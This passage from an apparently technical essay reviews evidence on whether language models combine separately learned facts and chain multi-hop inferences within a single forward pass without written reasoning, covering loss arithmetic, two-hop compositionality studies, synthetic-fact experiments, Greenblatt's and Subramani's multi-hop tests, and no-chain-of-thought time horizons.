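L = −(1/N) Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Now take a single context c, and let p(x | c) be the true probability that token x follows it. The expected penalty in that context is

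−Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Suppose one word follows a text 70 per cent of the time and another follows it 30 per cent of the time. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61 nats. The loss rises to 0.69 if the network gives them 0.5 each, and to 0.76 if it overconfidently gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

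So the first premise is a mathematical fact, but it is easy to read too much into it, because p is the probability of what people write, whether or not it is true. A hidden truth affects the loss only when it affects the text. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a user can prompt the model with an observation, such as a news report, but not with the fact itself.

The list of primes proves the second premise for arithmetic. The number 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, so a perfect predictor would be almost certain of them, and a network that has not memorised them has to compute them. Messy situations support the premise less well. A chain of merely probable inferences usually weakens with each step, so even a perfect predictor that followed the whole chain might change its probabilities only slightly at the end. Where a short route gives nearly the same probabilities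 as the long one, taking the long one also does little to reduce the network's loss.

### What one deduction is worth in training

Neither the mathematics of the loss nor the existence of hard texts shows that a model learns to make the inference during training. To get an idea of how strong the incentive is, suppose a deduction matters for one token in a million, and making it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so the average loss over a million tokens falls by about 0.0000022 nats per token.

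That is a very small gain. Suppose instead that a common word accounts for one token in a hundred, and the network raises the probability it assigns to that word when it occurs from 0.50 to 0.51. The average loss falls by about 0.0002 nats per token, 90 times as much. A network has a limited number of weights and layers, so at least early in training, using them to predict common words reduces the loss more.

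The gain shrinks further if a shortcut has already made the right token more likely. If a learned association has raised the token's probability to 0.6, the full deduction only has to raise it to 0.9. That reduces the loss on the token by about 0.41 nats instead of 2.2, less than a fifth as much.

Training may still teach rare deductions despite these figures. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain ten million of these one-in-a-million cases, so the network would train on many of them. If the same skill of feeding one conclusion into the next inference helped with one token in a thousand, and by the same amount each time, it would lower the average loss by 0.0022 nats, a thousand times more than the single deduction. The best reason to take the third premise seriously is that a general way to chain facts also helps with new texts, whereas memorising an answer helps only when that answer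 comes up again. Small gains like these also make up more of the remaining possible improvement as networks grow and use up the easy ones.

Training may also have difficulty producing such a skill, because it changes the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the current loss. A five-step chain with only three working steps may not improve the final prediction, in which case the loss on that token doesn't push the weights toward the other two. The difficulty is smaller if the network has learned each step for some other purpose. Birth years and prizewinners, for example, are each useful for predicting other text, so the network may only need to learn the links between them. Whether it learns those links has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the size of the loss.

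The calculation also weakens the common inference that a lower loss means deeper reasoning. Sutskever called more accurate next-word prediction perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT. But if one model's average loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's, the difference is about 4,500 times what our rare deduction contributes. Better prediction of grammar, facts and style could account for all of it. Average loss is therefore a poor measure of long deduction, and a model could improve a lot on one without improving on the other.

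### What training rewards and what it finds

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued about this gap. One objected that the loss a particular system reaches depends more on the system's limits and design than on the lowest possible loss. Defenders of the post replied that this was irrelevant to Yudkowsky's argument, which they took to be that the objective keeps rewarding better inference after a model has reached human level. The objector did not dispute that claim. Another commenter noted that the same holds for practically any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi.

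With this reply, Yudkowsky's argument holds, but it no longer bears on what current base models do. Calculating pi also rewards unlimited ability, but that doesn't mean every program trained to do it will have that ability. One commenter agreed with the post while expecting language models to be a dead end, and those two views are consistent.

Two works agree that situational awareness, meaning a model's understanding of its own situation and how it fits into the world, does or could help it predict text, but they disagree about whether training would produce it. Hubinger and colleagues say that this understanding is "only minimally relevant" to how well a model does in pre-training. They still expect it to develop because it would help a little with several kinds of text, and they think acquiring it will eventually be the most efficient improvement left. For instance, a model that understood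 its own workings could better predict what other AIs write or what papers on machine learning report. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* considers the same possibility for models trained only to predict, and finds it not particularly likely. Neither work measures how much the understanding would lower the loss.

Defenders of prediction can also point to predictive coding, the theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by constantly trying to predict what its senses will report next, and builds a model of the world in doing so. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a very close, though not exact, analogue of how language models learn. If the theory is right, a system trained to predict can learn more than surface patterns. The theory gives less support to the claim that base models make long inferences, because a person working out who committed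 a murder can think for an hour and take notes before saying the name, whereas a base model that has to produce the name as its next token can't.

Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit. They argue in detail for models as predictors of the world, but they expect written reasoning to let models solve tasks that they could not solve in a single forward pass. They therefore don't assume that all the necessary inference fits inside one prediction.

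## Whether two separately learned facts get combined

A model that can't combine two stored facts within a forward pass can't follow a longer chain there either, so researchers have tested inferences from two facts far more than longer ones. Their results range from complete failure to success in more than 80% of cases. Much of this variation seems to depend on how the training text used the facts.

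### Early measurements

Ofir Press and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in 2023. They took two-hop questions for which a model could recall both underlying facts separately, and called the share it still got wrong the "compositionality gap". This measure distinguishes failing to combine facts from not knowing them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* recounts that they found a significant gap in several models. A year later, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is, and found that success varied widely between subject areas.

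Neither study checked whether the subject and the answer of a question had appeared together in training text. Some of the same researchers did so in a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for documents containing both the celebrity in each of Press's questions and the answer. They found at least one such document for 85 per cent of the questions. The figure was 100 per cent for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 88 per cent for questions about the literature laureate of a celebrity's birth year.

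If two names appear in the same document, a right answer connecting them is no longer good evidence that the model made an inference. It doesn't prove that the model took the shortcut either, since a long list of names can contain almost any pair.

### Questions without a shortcut

Yang and colleagues then built a set of questions that leaves as few shortcuts as possible. They started with about 100,000 pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. They dropped a question if its subject and its answer, under any of their known names, appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. About 32,000 questions remained, and removing some of the most common type left 7,232.

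They also removed questions whose subject reveals the bridge entity. Anyone can guess the country of the University of Washington from its name, so a question about that country's national anthem requires only one hop. To find these questions, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone.

Two more checks exclude questions based on the tested model's answers. Suppose a model correctly names the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. If it gives the same answer when "the person" replaces her name, it may just be naming a likely host, so the question doesn't count for that model. A question also doesn't count if the model writes "1984" before the answer, because it has written out the intermediate step. The final score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model can recall both facts.

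The best models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both post-trained. They scored only 7.6 and 8.4 per cent overall, but those averages hide a huge difference between two kinds of bridge entity:

| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% |

The overall scores are low because about 96 per cent of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer, as does the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent overall when it could write out its reasoning, so it had the facts and could use them once it had written down the year.

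The researchers give examples of both outcomes from Qwen 2 72B, apparently the base version. The model had learned that the Royal University of Law and Economics is in Cambodia and that Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach", and it correctly named the anthem of the country where that university is based. It had also learned that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, but when asked who won the prize in the year Nyenrode was founded, it answered Albert Camus.

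The score for countries is based on at most 166 questions, so its exact value is uncertain, but sampling error can't explain a gap of nearly 80 points. A leftover shortcut doesn't seem to explain it either. Yang and colleagues also ran the country questions through Google Search and dropped every one whose subject and answer appeared on the same page. For the five models that still had enough questions, the score fell by an average of only 3 per cent of its value.

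The score for years may understate how well models do on famous people. Famous people appear in documents with almost everyone else, so the filter tends to leave obscure subjects, whose birth years a model presumably stores less firmly even when it can recall them. Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set made without the filter and the other checks. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, but some of it could come from the better-known names. Both models date from 2024, and Greenblatt's tests of newer post-trained models show that 6 per cent was not a permanent limit.

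### A base model checked against all its training text

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, including base and post-trained versions of the same networks. They gave base models an unfinished sentence to continue, but instructed post-trained models to fill in a blank without explaining. A difference between the two versions' scores could therefore come from the wording of the prompt as well as from the training. Some base models, especially the Qwen 2 ones, continued the prompt with a numbered list of possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, and the researchers excluded those cases.

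The most direct evidence about a base model comes from OLMo 7B. Its developers published its entire training text in order, along with 557 snapshots of the network from different points in training. Yang and colleagues could therefore search the training text itself to verify that a question's subject and answer never appeared together. That left 110 two-hop questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after it had learned both facts.

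This shows that next-token prediction alone can teach a network to combine two natural facts, at least occasionally. But the test is lenient, because a question counted as a success if any of several hundred snapshots answered it, which left many chances for a lucky answer. The model learning the single facts first does little to rule out luck, since a model usually learns them early. Thirteen cases are also too few to show what kind of fact OLMo could combine, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

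### Invented facts

Experiments with synthetic facts avoid these doubts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 trios of two people and a city. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They wrote each question and answer in 30 different ways and trained four post-trained models on them, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, both with and without written steps. This gave the models plenty of practice in combining facts. For the other 243 trios, the training data included only the separate facts.

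On those 243 trios the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they combined them well when they wrote the steps out. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. For two of the models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability assigned to the right city. It was no higher than that of a city from some other question, so these two models had not made even partial progress towards the answer.

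The team tried two remedies. Within a forward pass, the network can use Hay to look up a birthplace only if it stores the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, so bad ordering alone could not explain a score at chance. The team trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones anyway, and the models still failed. They then added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing Hay internally while it processed the words "Russ's spouse". The network learned to do this for the trios trained with this signal but not for new ones.

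Two other changes did help. The models scored above chance when both facts about a trio appeared in the same training document, and also, with no extra training, when both facts appeared in the prompt among ten unrelated trios. The researchers point out that when the facts share a document, "Russ" helps the network predict "Showing" directly. The same-document result may therefore show a learned association instead of a combination of the two facts.

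The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. Nobody had written about her before, so the model had to connect her to Scala and Scala to its creator, Martin Odersky. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It correctly answered the questions that required both facts about 20 per cent of the time, nearly a third of the rate expected if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

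No shortcut can explain that score, so it is the strongest evidence that a language model can combine two facts it learned separately. The extra training on the invented facts included no examples of two-hop questions, so it didn't teach the model to combine them. But Llama had already been post-trained, and it is not known whether the ability came from that or from pre-training.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that networks did better when one of the two facts was real than when both were invented. If networks stored invented facts in a form that couldn't be combined with other facts, using one real fact shouldn't have helped. The researchers also ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and number of paraphrases as explanations. In all 17 sets, however, the invented fact came first in the chain and the real one second, and experiments on smaller networks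 suggest that this order matters.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, asked what kind of training text would teach a network to combine facts. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer, a place of work, a friend and an enemy. They split the people into halves, keeping each person in the same half as their friend and enemy. Then they trained small networks from scratch on short biographies of everyone.

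The researchers added text connecting two facts for only half of the people. Some of this text left out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and some named her, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". They also wrote the same content as bare records with labelled fields. After pre-training, they trained the networks further on questions about three quarters of the people in the connected half. They then tested the networks on two-hop questions about the remaining quarter and about the people who had appeared only in separate biographies.

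| Text added for one half of the people | Accuracy, people in the added text | Accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences without the bridge | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sentences naming the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Records without the bridge | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Records naming the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Records of both kinds | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sentences of both kinds | 0.68 | 0.01 |
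| Sentences and records of both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Everything | 0.71 | 0.01 |

The last column shows that no format helped with people who had never appeared in connecting text. A network trained with no added text recalled 97 per cent of the single facts about these people but still scored 0.01 on two-hop questions, so missing knowledge does not explain the failure. A second design, modelled on Llama, gave the same pattern, scoring at most 0.78 for people in the added text and at most 0.02 for the rest.

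Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see connecting text in pre-training to combine facts. The scores in the middle column are weaker evidence that seeing such text is enough, because the design kept the test questions out of the later question training but not out of the pre-training text. A sentence like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already states the conclusion, so a model that has memorised it can answer by recalling one fact.

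When the network with the best format had learned both underlying facts, it answered the two-hop question correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent overall. If the two figures are comparable, this also suggests that the network wasn't combining the facts, because having learned both should have raised its score. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught it associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

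The experiment has other limits. The researchers tested the nine formats on networks with about 124 million weights, and tested larger ones, up to 774 million, only without the added text. All of these are tiny by current standards. The two-hop questions covered only friends and enemies, the text was entirely artificial, and the training on questions meant that the tested networks were no longer strictly base models. Karmim and colleagues say they can't tell whether ordinary documents, in which related facts often appear close together, would have the same effect as their connecting sentences.

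### What happens between the two recalls

Other researchers have looked inside networks to see where the combination fails. According to a summary by Balesni and colleagues, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that a model often identifies the bridge entity but then doesn't use it in its later layers. Yang and colleagues add that the bridge may appear too late in the forward pass, or not at all. To test this, they copied the network's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a different prompt that made the network name whatever the state represented. Mistral 7B named the bridge more often for countries than for years, which fits the difference in scores.

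In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, computes two-hop answers. According to Balesni and colleagues, the researchers found a two-hop circuit that goes through the bridge, as well as shortcut circuits. Both kinds of circuit may therefore contribute to the same answer, so it may not be possible to classify that answer as either inferred or recalled.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of the failure in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities. The facts were strings of symbols, but Russ, Hay and Showing can illustrate them. The one-hop facts "Russ, spouse: Hay" and "Hay, birthplace: Showing" combine into the two-hop fact "Russ, spouse, birthplace: Showing". The network trained on all the one-hop facts and on 273,600 two-hop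 examples built from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent never appeared in a two-hop example during training.

After long training, the network answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. It later made progress on questions whose first fact, such as Russ's marriage to Hay, had appeared only on its own. But if the second fact, such as Hay's birthplace, had appeared only on its own, the network's accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained.

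Zhang and colleagues explain this by following the computation through the layers. To answer the two-hop question, the network does the following:

1. While it processes "spouse", the lower layers look up whom Russ married. By the fifth layer, the internal state at that word represents Hay.
2. While it processes "birthplace", the upper layers fetch that representation of Hay and use it to look up where she was born.
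3. The last layers turn the result into a prediction of "Showing".

The network processes the single fact about Hay differently. The prompt contains her name, so the lower layers can look up her birthplace at once. By the fifth layer the state already represents that birthplace, Showing, and the upper layers only have to output it. This training doesn't teach the upper layers to find her birthplace from an internal representation of Hay. They learn that only from two-hop examples, which ask where somebody's spouse, boss or sister was born and require the network to work out first that this person is Hay. Without such examples, the upper layers receive the representation of Hay and output her name instead of looking up her birthplace.

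Several experiments support this account. In one, Zhang and colleagues replaced the internal state for Hay in a two-hop question with the state for Hay from an unrelated single fact. As training went on, the network gave the right answer more and more often despite the swap, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was using the state. In another experiment, a simple linear formula reproduced almost everything the upper layers do to a single fact but fitted two-hop questions noticeably worse.

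Their strongest evidence comes from training only the upper layers a little more on the 5 per cent of facts that had never appeared in two-hop examples. They presented these facts as internal states instead of words and included no further two-hop questions. The network then did much better on questions it had always failed. This training should have changed little if the missing skill had been something other than looking up facts from internal states.

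The account also explains why storing birthplaces in higher layers didn't help Balesni and colleagues. Their models learned each birthplace from a prompt that contained the person's name, such as "Hay", so the higher layers learned to respond to the state that the name produces. That state need not resemble the one that "Russ's spouse" produces. Balesni and colleagues had already suggested that a network learns one representation of Hay for naming her and another for recalling facts about her, and that naming her internally doesn't supply the representation that the lookup needs.

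A looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token, removes much of this mismatch. The layers that look up Hay's birthplace from her name run again after the network has identified her as Russ's spouse. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The internal state for Hay in the fifth layer then had a similarity of 0.81 to the state for the word "Hay" in the first, on a scale where 1 is identical. In the ordinary network, the similarity was about zero. Accuracy rose to 97 per cent when only the birthplace was missing from two-hop examples, and to 84 per cent when the marriage was missing too. On natural-language sentences made from real facts, it was 79 and 66 per cent respectively.

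### Training on every token

In most of these small experiments, the network has to predict only the answer to each question, whereas a base model also has to predict every token before it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to how a base model learns.

One experiment used two separate worlds of 500 entities each, with 5,000 facts per world. A network was trained on all the facts, written as sentences of the form "a's mother is b", and on 10,000 two-hop sentences about only one of the worlds, of the form "a's mother's birthplace is c". The experiment tested whether the network could answer two-hop questions about the other world, whose facts it knew but had never seen combined.

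An ordinary eight-layer network, a looped one and a more elaborate looped design from earlier research each answered at most 1.2 per cent of these questions correctly, whether trained on every token or only on answers. Accuracy stayed below 32 per cent even on new questions about the world that did appear in two-hop sentences.

The looped network's failure seems to conflict with the success that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the likely reason is that it had fewer two-hop training examples. Zhang and colleagues gave their network about 7 for each fact that appeared in such examples, while Zhang and Chen gave theirs 2, or 4 in a repeat of the test. Zhang and Chen point out that other looped networks succeeded with about 7 and about 13. Their own networks failed under both kinds of training, so the failure is not evidence that predicting every token prevents a network from combining facts.

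Baton is a looped network built to combine facts, so that the effect of training on every token could be tested. It feeds the bridge entity into its second pass in the same form as a word in the input. When the most reliable version of Baton trained only on answers, its accuracy on the unfamiliar world reached 99 per cent and stayed there. When it trained on every token, accuracy peaked at an average of 78 per cent and fell to an average of 49 per cent by the end, with final figures ranging from 14 to 86 per cent across six training runs.

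So next-token training taught this network to combine facts it had never seen together, then partly destroyed that ability. During the decline, the network still recalled every individual fact and nearly always found the bridge. Its errors came in looking up the answer from the bridge, the same step where the ordinary network went wrong in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

Zhang and Chen had an obvious suspect, which they could examine exactly because they had written the training text themselves. After "a's mother's", any of ten relations could follow, but the training text contained only about two of them for each such phrase. A network can lower its loss by memorising which ones. They divided the expected loss into

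L = H + R + Δ.

H is the uncertainty that remains for a network that has memorised the frequencies in the training text. R is how much lower that network's loss is than the loss of a network that knows the facts but treats all entities alike. Only Δ depends on the actual network, and it ranges from zero for the network that treats all entities alike to −R for the one that has memorised everything. In this text R was 2.03 nats per two-hop sentence, of which 1.37 came from the choice of relation after "a's mother's", so the network has a strong incentive to memorise details that are irrelevant to combining facts.

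Memorisation explains only part of the fall in accuracy. When Zhang and Chen changed the training targets so that memorising brought no gain, accuracy reached a higher peak of 93 per cent but still fell to 58 per cent by the end. It stayed at 99 to 100 per cent only when they also stopped training the network to predict the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know why predicting those words lowers accuracy.

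A base model always has to predict those words, so the finding suggests that pre-training may work against a skill it also teaches. This evidence is tentative because the networks had only a few million weights and saw a single sentence pattern. With another common way of encoding word order, which Llama models use, accuracy declined somewhat even when the networks were trained on answers alone.

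### Why large models can combine natural facts

The small networks fail completely on facts they have never seen in combination, but much larger models can name the anthem of the country where a university is based, even when no known document mentions both the university and the anthem. No experiment has yet established why the results differ.

Yang and colleagues speculate that models learn facts about countries in combination more often during pre-training. The mechanism that Zhang and colleagues found makes this more plausible, because it doesn't require any training text to mention the university and the anthem together. It is enough if other texts lead the network to Cambodia without naming it and then mention something about the country, such as its capital, currency or anthem. People often write "her home country's anthem" but seldom "the literature laureate of her birth year", so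 a network gets little practice in looking up a prizewinner from a year it has only worked out internally.

The same idea would explain the experiment with Scala. Models needed no practice with the invented fact about Nadia, because it came first in the chain. The second fact, who created Scala, was real, and models may well have seen it used this way in ordinary text. With Russ and Hay, the second fact was invented too, and no training text had required models to recall Hay's birthplace without naming her. Reversing the order, with a real fact first and an invented one second, would test this explanation. If models need to have seen the second fact used this way, they should fail.

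In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, sentences that named the bridge did not improve two-hop accuracy on their own. This is a problem for the explanation because ordinary writers usually do name the bridge. For example, they write that somebody was born in Cambodia and then describe Cambodia. The explanation therefore depends on how often writers leave the bridge out, which none of these studies measured in real training text. Yang and colleagues call their own version of the idea an untested hypothesis.

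Related facts also often appear in the same document, and Balesni and colleagues showed that this makes them easier to combine. Shared documents can't easily explain the results for countries, because it would help to have seen the university and the anthem together, and the filter removed questions where those two appeared in the same document.

Size may help indirectly. Balesni and colleagues mention that a network may store some facts more than once. A large network trained on the same fact thousands of times could hold one copy in its lower layers and another in higher layers, where it can still use a bridge it has just identified. But size alone has made little difference in tests so far. Without connecting text, accuracy stayed at 0.01 when Karmim and colleagues increased model size from 124 million to 774 million weights, and Yang and colleagues found that larger versions of commercial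 models did only slightly better.

If exposure is what matters, a base model's ability to combine facts depends partly on which facts they are, and is not a general skill it can apply to anything it knows. The ability would be strongest for facts about countries, capitals and famous people, which writers constantly mention indirectly, and weakest for facts that the training text states only once or twice, always naming the subject. Finding the hidden truth about a messy real situation would often require these rarely stated facts.

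## How many steps a model can take without writing them down

A model that combines two stored facts has made one inference. Greenblatt tested whether models can use the result of one inference in the next. He wrote questions of two, three and four hops about facts the models already knew, and required them to answer immediately. The best model got about a third of the three-hop questions right, and none did much better than chance on four hops. All the models he tested were post-trained. GPT-6 Astra, which is also post-trained, went further in a later, informal test. The evidence closest to base models comes from small networks trained on invented facts.

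### Greenblatt's questions

Each question starts from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. A template turns that number, N, into the next question, which may be which state was the Nth to join the union, which element has atomic number N, or who won a certain prize in the year 1900 plus N. The question after that can be about the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or the winner's year or day of birth. If the result is again a number, the chain can continue. One four-hop question goes from the atomic number of magnesium to the Nobel laureate whose prize year depends on it, then to the day of the month on which that laureate was born, and finally to the element whose atomic number equals that day.

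Greenblatt also left out Nobel Prize years with several winners and never used the same kind of template twice in a chain. To check that the questions were fair, he let Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, write out its reasoning. It got 96.8 per cent of them right overall, and more than 95 per cent at every chain length.

The scores were far lower without written reasoning. The filler columns show the results when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

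| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7 per cent on two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent on three-hop questions. A model that always gave the most common answer could score almost 5 per cent, so GPT-4's three-hop score is no evidence that it can make three-hop inferences, and Opus 4's is very weak evidence.

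Greenblatt thinks there is slightly less than a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores. He limited its replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The four-hop results are also evidence against hidden reasoning, because a model that was writing out its steps should have done well on those questions too.

### Where the chains break

Forgotten facts explain almost none of the errors. Opus 4.5 got 99.7 per cent of the single-hop questions right. If it had failed only when it couldn't recall a fact, it would have got about 99.4 per cent (0.997²) of the two-hop questions right, and about 99.1 per cent of the three-hop ones. Instead, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31 per cent of the two-hop questions right.

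Gemini's scores also suggest that something changes between three hops and four. It got 60 per cent of two-hop questions right, and these need one combination. If it made each further combination equally reliably, it would get 36 per cent of three-hop questions and about 22 per cent of four-hop questions right. It got 34 per cent on three hops, but on four hops it was at or near chance, which is well below 22 per cent. The four-hop questions use a different mix of templates, which may explain some of the shortfall. If the templates don't explain the rest, the third combination must be much harder than the first two.

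Greenblatt then removed the need for recall by giving Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each hop. The model only had to find the right row in one table and use the result in the next. When he repeated the question and the tables in the prompt, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 can therefore do four dependent lookups in a forward pass. It has trouble when it must recall the facts from its weights, as one would expect if it learned to look up a fact from a name in the text but not from an internal representation of that name.

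The choice of facts also affects the results. On a set of two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt considered better known, filler raised Opus 4's score from 31 to 52 per cent but lowered Gemini's from 60 to 53 per cent. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini recalls award winners unusually well, and this set didn't include questions about them.

### What filler tokens add

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score and Opus 4's two-hop score, even though the numbers contain no information about the question. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

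The network computes at every token of the prompt, so filler tokens allow more computation. Computation at a later token can use results from earlier ones, but in an ordinary network each layer can use only results from lower layers. This means 300 extra tokens don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. They allow more computation in parallel, and the network might use it to make several attempts at the same recall, for example. Since the extra tokens helped so much, a shortage of layers can't have been the only reason for the original failures.

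Greenblatt counts the result as reasoning within a single forward pass, because he supplied the filler himself and the model wrote no intermediate results. Someone testing a base model could add filler in the same way, but we can't infer from these gains how much it would help, because a model has to learn to use such tokens and post-training may have taught some of that.

### How Gao's two questions came out

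Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered Gao's easier question, about uranium and Euler, correctly in all 128 attempts. Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 always answered it correctly when the prompt included ten solved examples or repeated the question five times. The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals a sum. Gemini answered it correctly 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

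Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes". One could quibble with this, because the original terms probably did not allow solved examples in the prompt, and Greenblatt found it hard to stop Gemini from reasoning when the prompt had none. Subramani noticed in September 2026 that one of the markets still stood at 68 per cent, months after it should have closed.

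A single question might be unusually easy, so Greenblatt also wrote larger sets of both kinds of question. When models only had to add two recalled numbers, Gemini scored 89.0 per cent and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Gemini fell to 36.0 per cent and Opus 4.5 to 7.3 per cent. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own but becomes hard when the model has to work out the number first. Gao was therefore right about where the difficulty lay, though he underestimated how soon models would begin to overcome it.

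### GPT-6 Astra on longer chains

Subramani asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 questions and told them to give the answer as their first token. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

One question starts from the city where Albert Einstein was born. It moves to the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor whose name that capital's airport bears. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. That makes five recalls, plus counting the letters. Subramani also asked three shorter versions, each of which supplied one more of the intermediate answers:

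| Facts to recall | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 4 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| 3 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| 2 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Accuracy drops from 62 to 20 per cent even though the only extra fact is Einstein's birthplace, which Astra almost certainly learned, so the length of the chain seems to be the problem. The 20 per cent may reflect guessing rather than five-hop inference. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed a plausible length would be right about one time in seven, and four right answers out of 20 is too close to that rate to rule out guessing. The results for three and four recalls are well above that rate.

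Another question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. That grain is used to brew the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra was right every time and Sol once in 20 attempts. The question nominally takes four recalls, but the country and the grain are so closely associated that a model could get from one to the other without recalling the drink. In a separate task, neither model ever decoded a short message in a cipher after seeing one worked example.

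Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four to five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two to three. These figures are rough because the study covers only two models and has no error bars, and Subramani warns that the hop counts in its charts may be off by one. Repeating one question 50 times also measures how reliably a model answers that question, but is little evidence about other chains of the same length. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results, since Subramani had just made up many of the questions. The study is good evidence that post-trained models improved a lot within a year, but only weak evidence of exactly where they now fail.

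### Time horizons without written reasoning

Another way to measure unwritten reasoning is by how long the same task takes a person. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, did this with a large collection of benchmarks, and its authors later ran Astra on most of them in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. They fitted a curve to the model's success rate p on tasks that take people a time t. The curve is a logistic function, and the reported figures fit the form

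p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b)),

where a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is e^(−b/a).

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. Astra's was estimated at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. *Think Fast* had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

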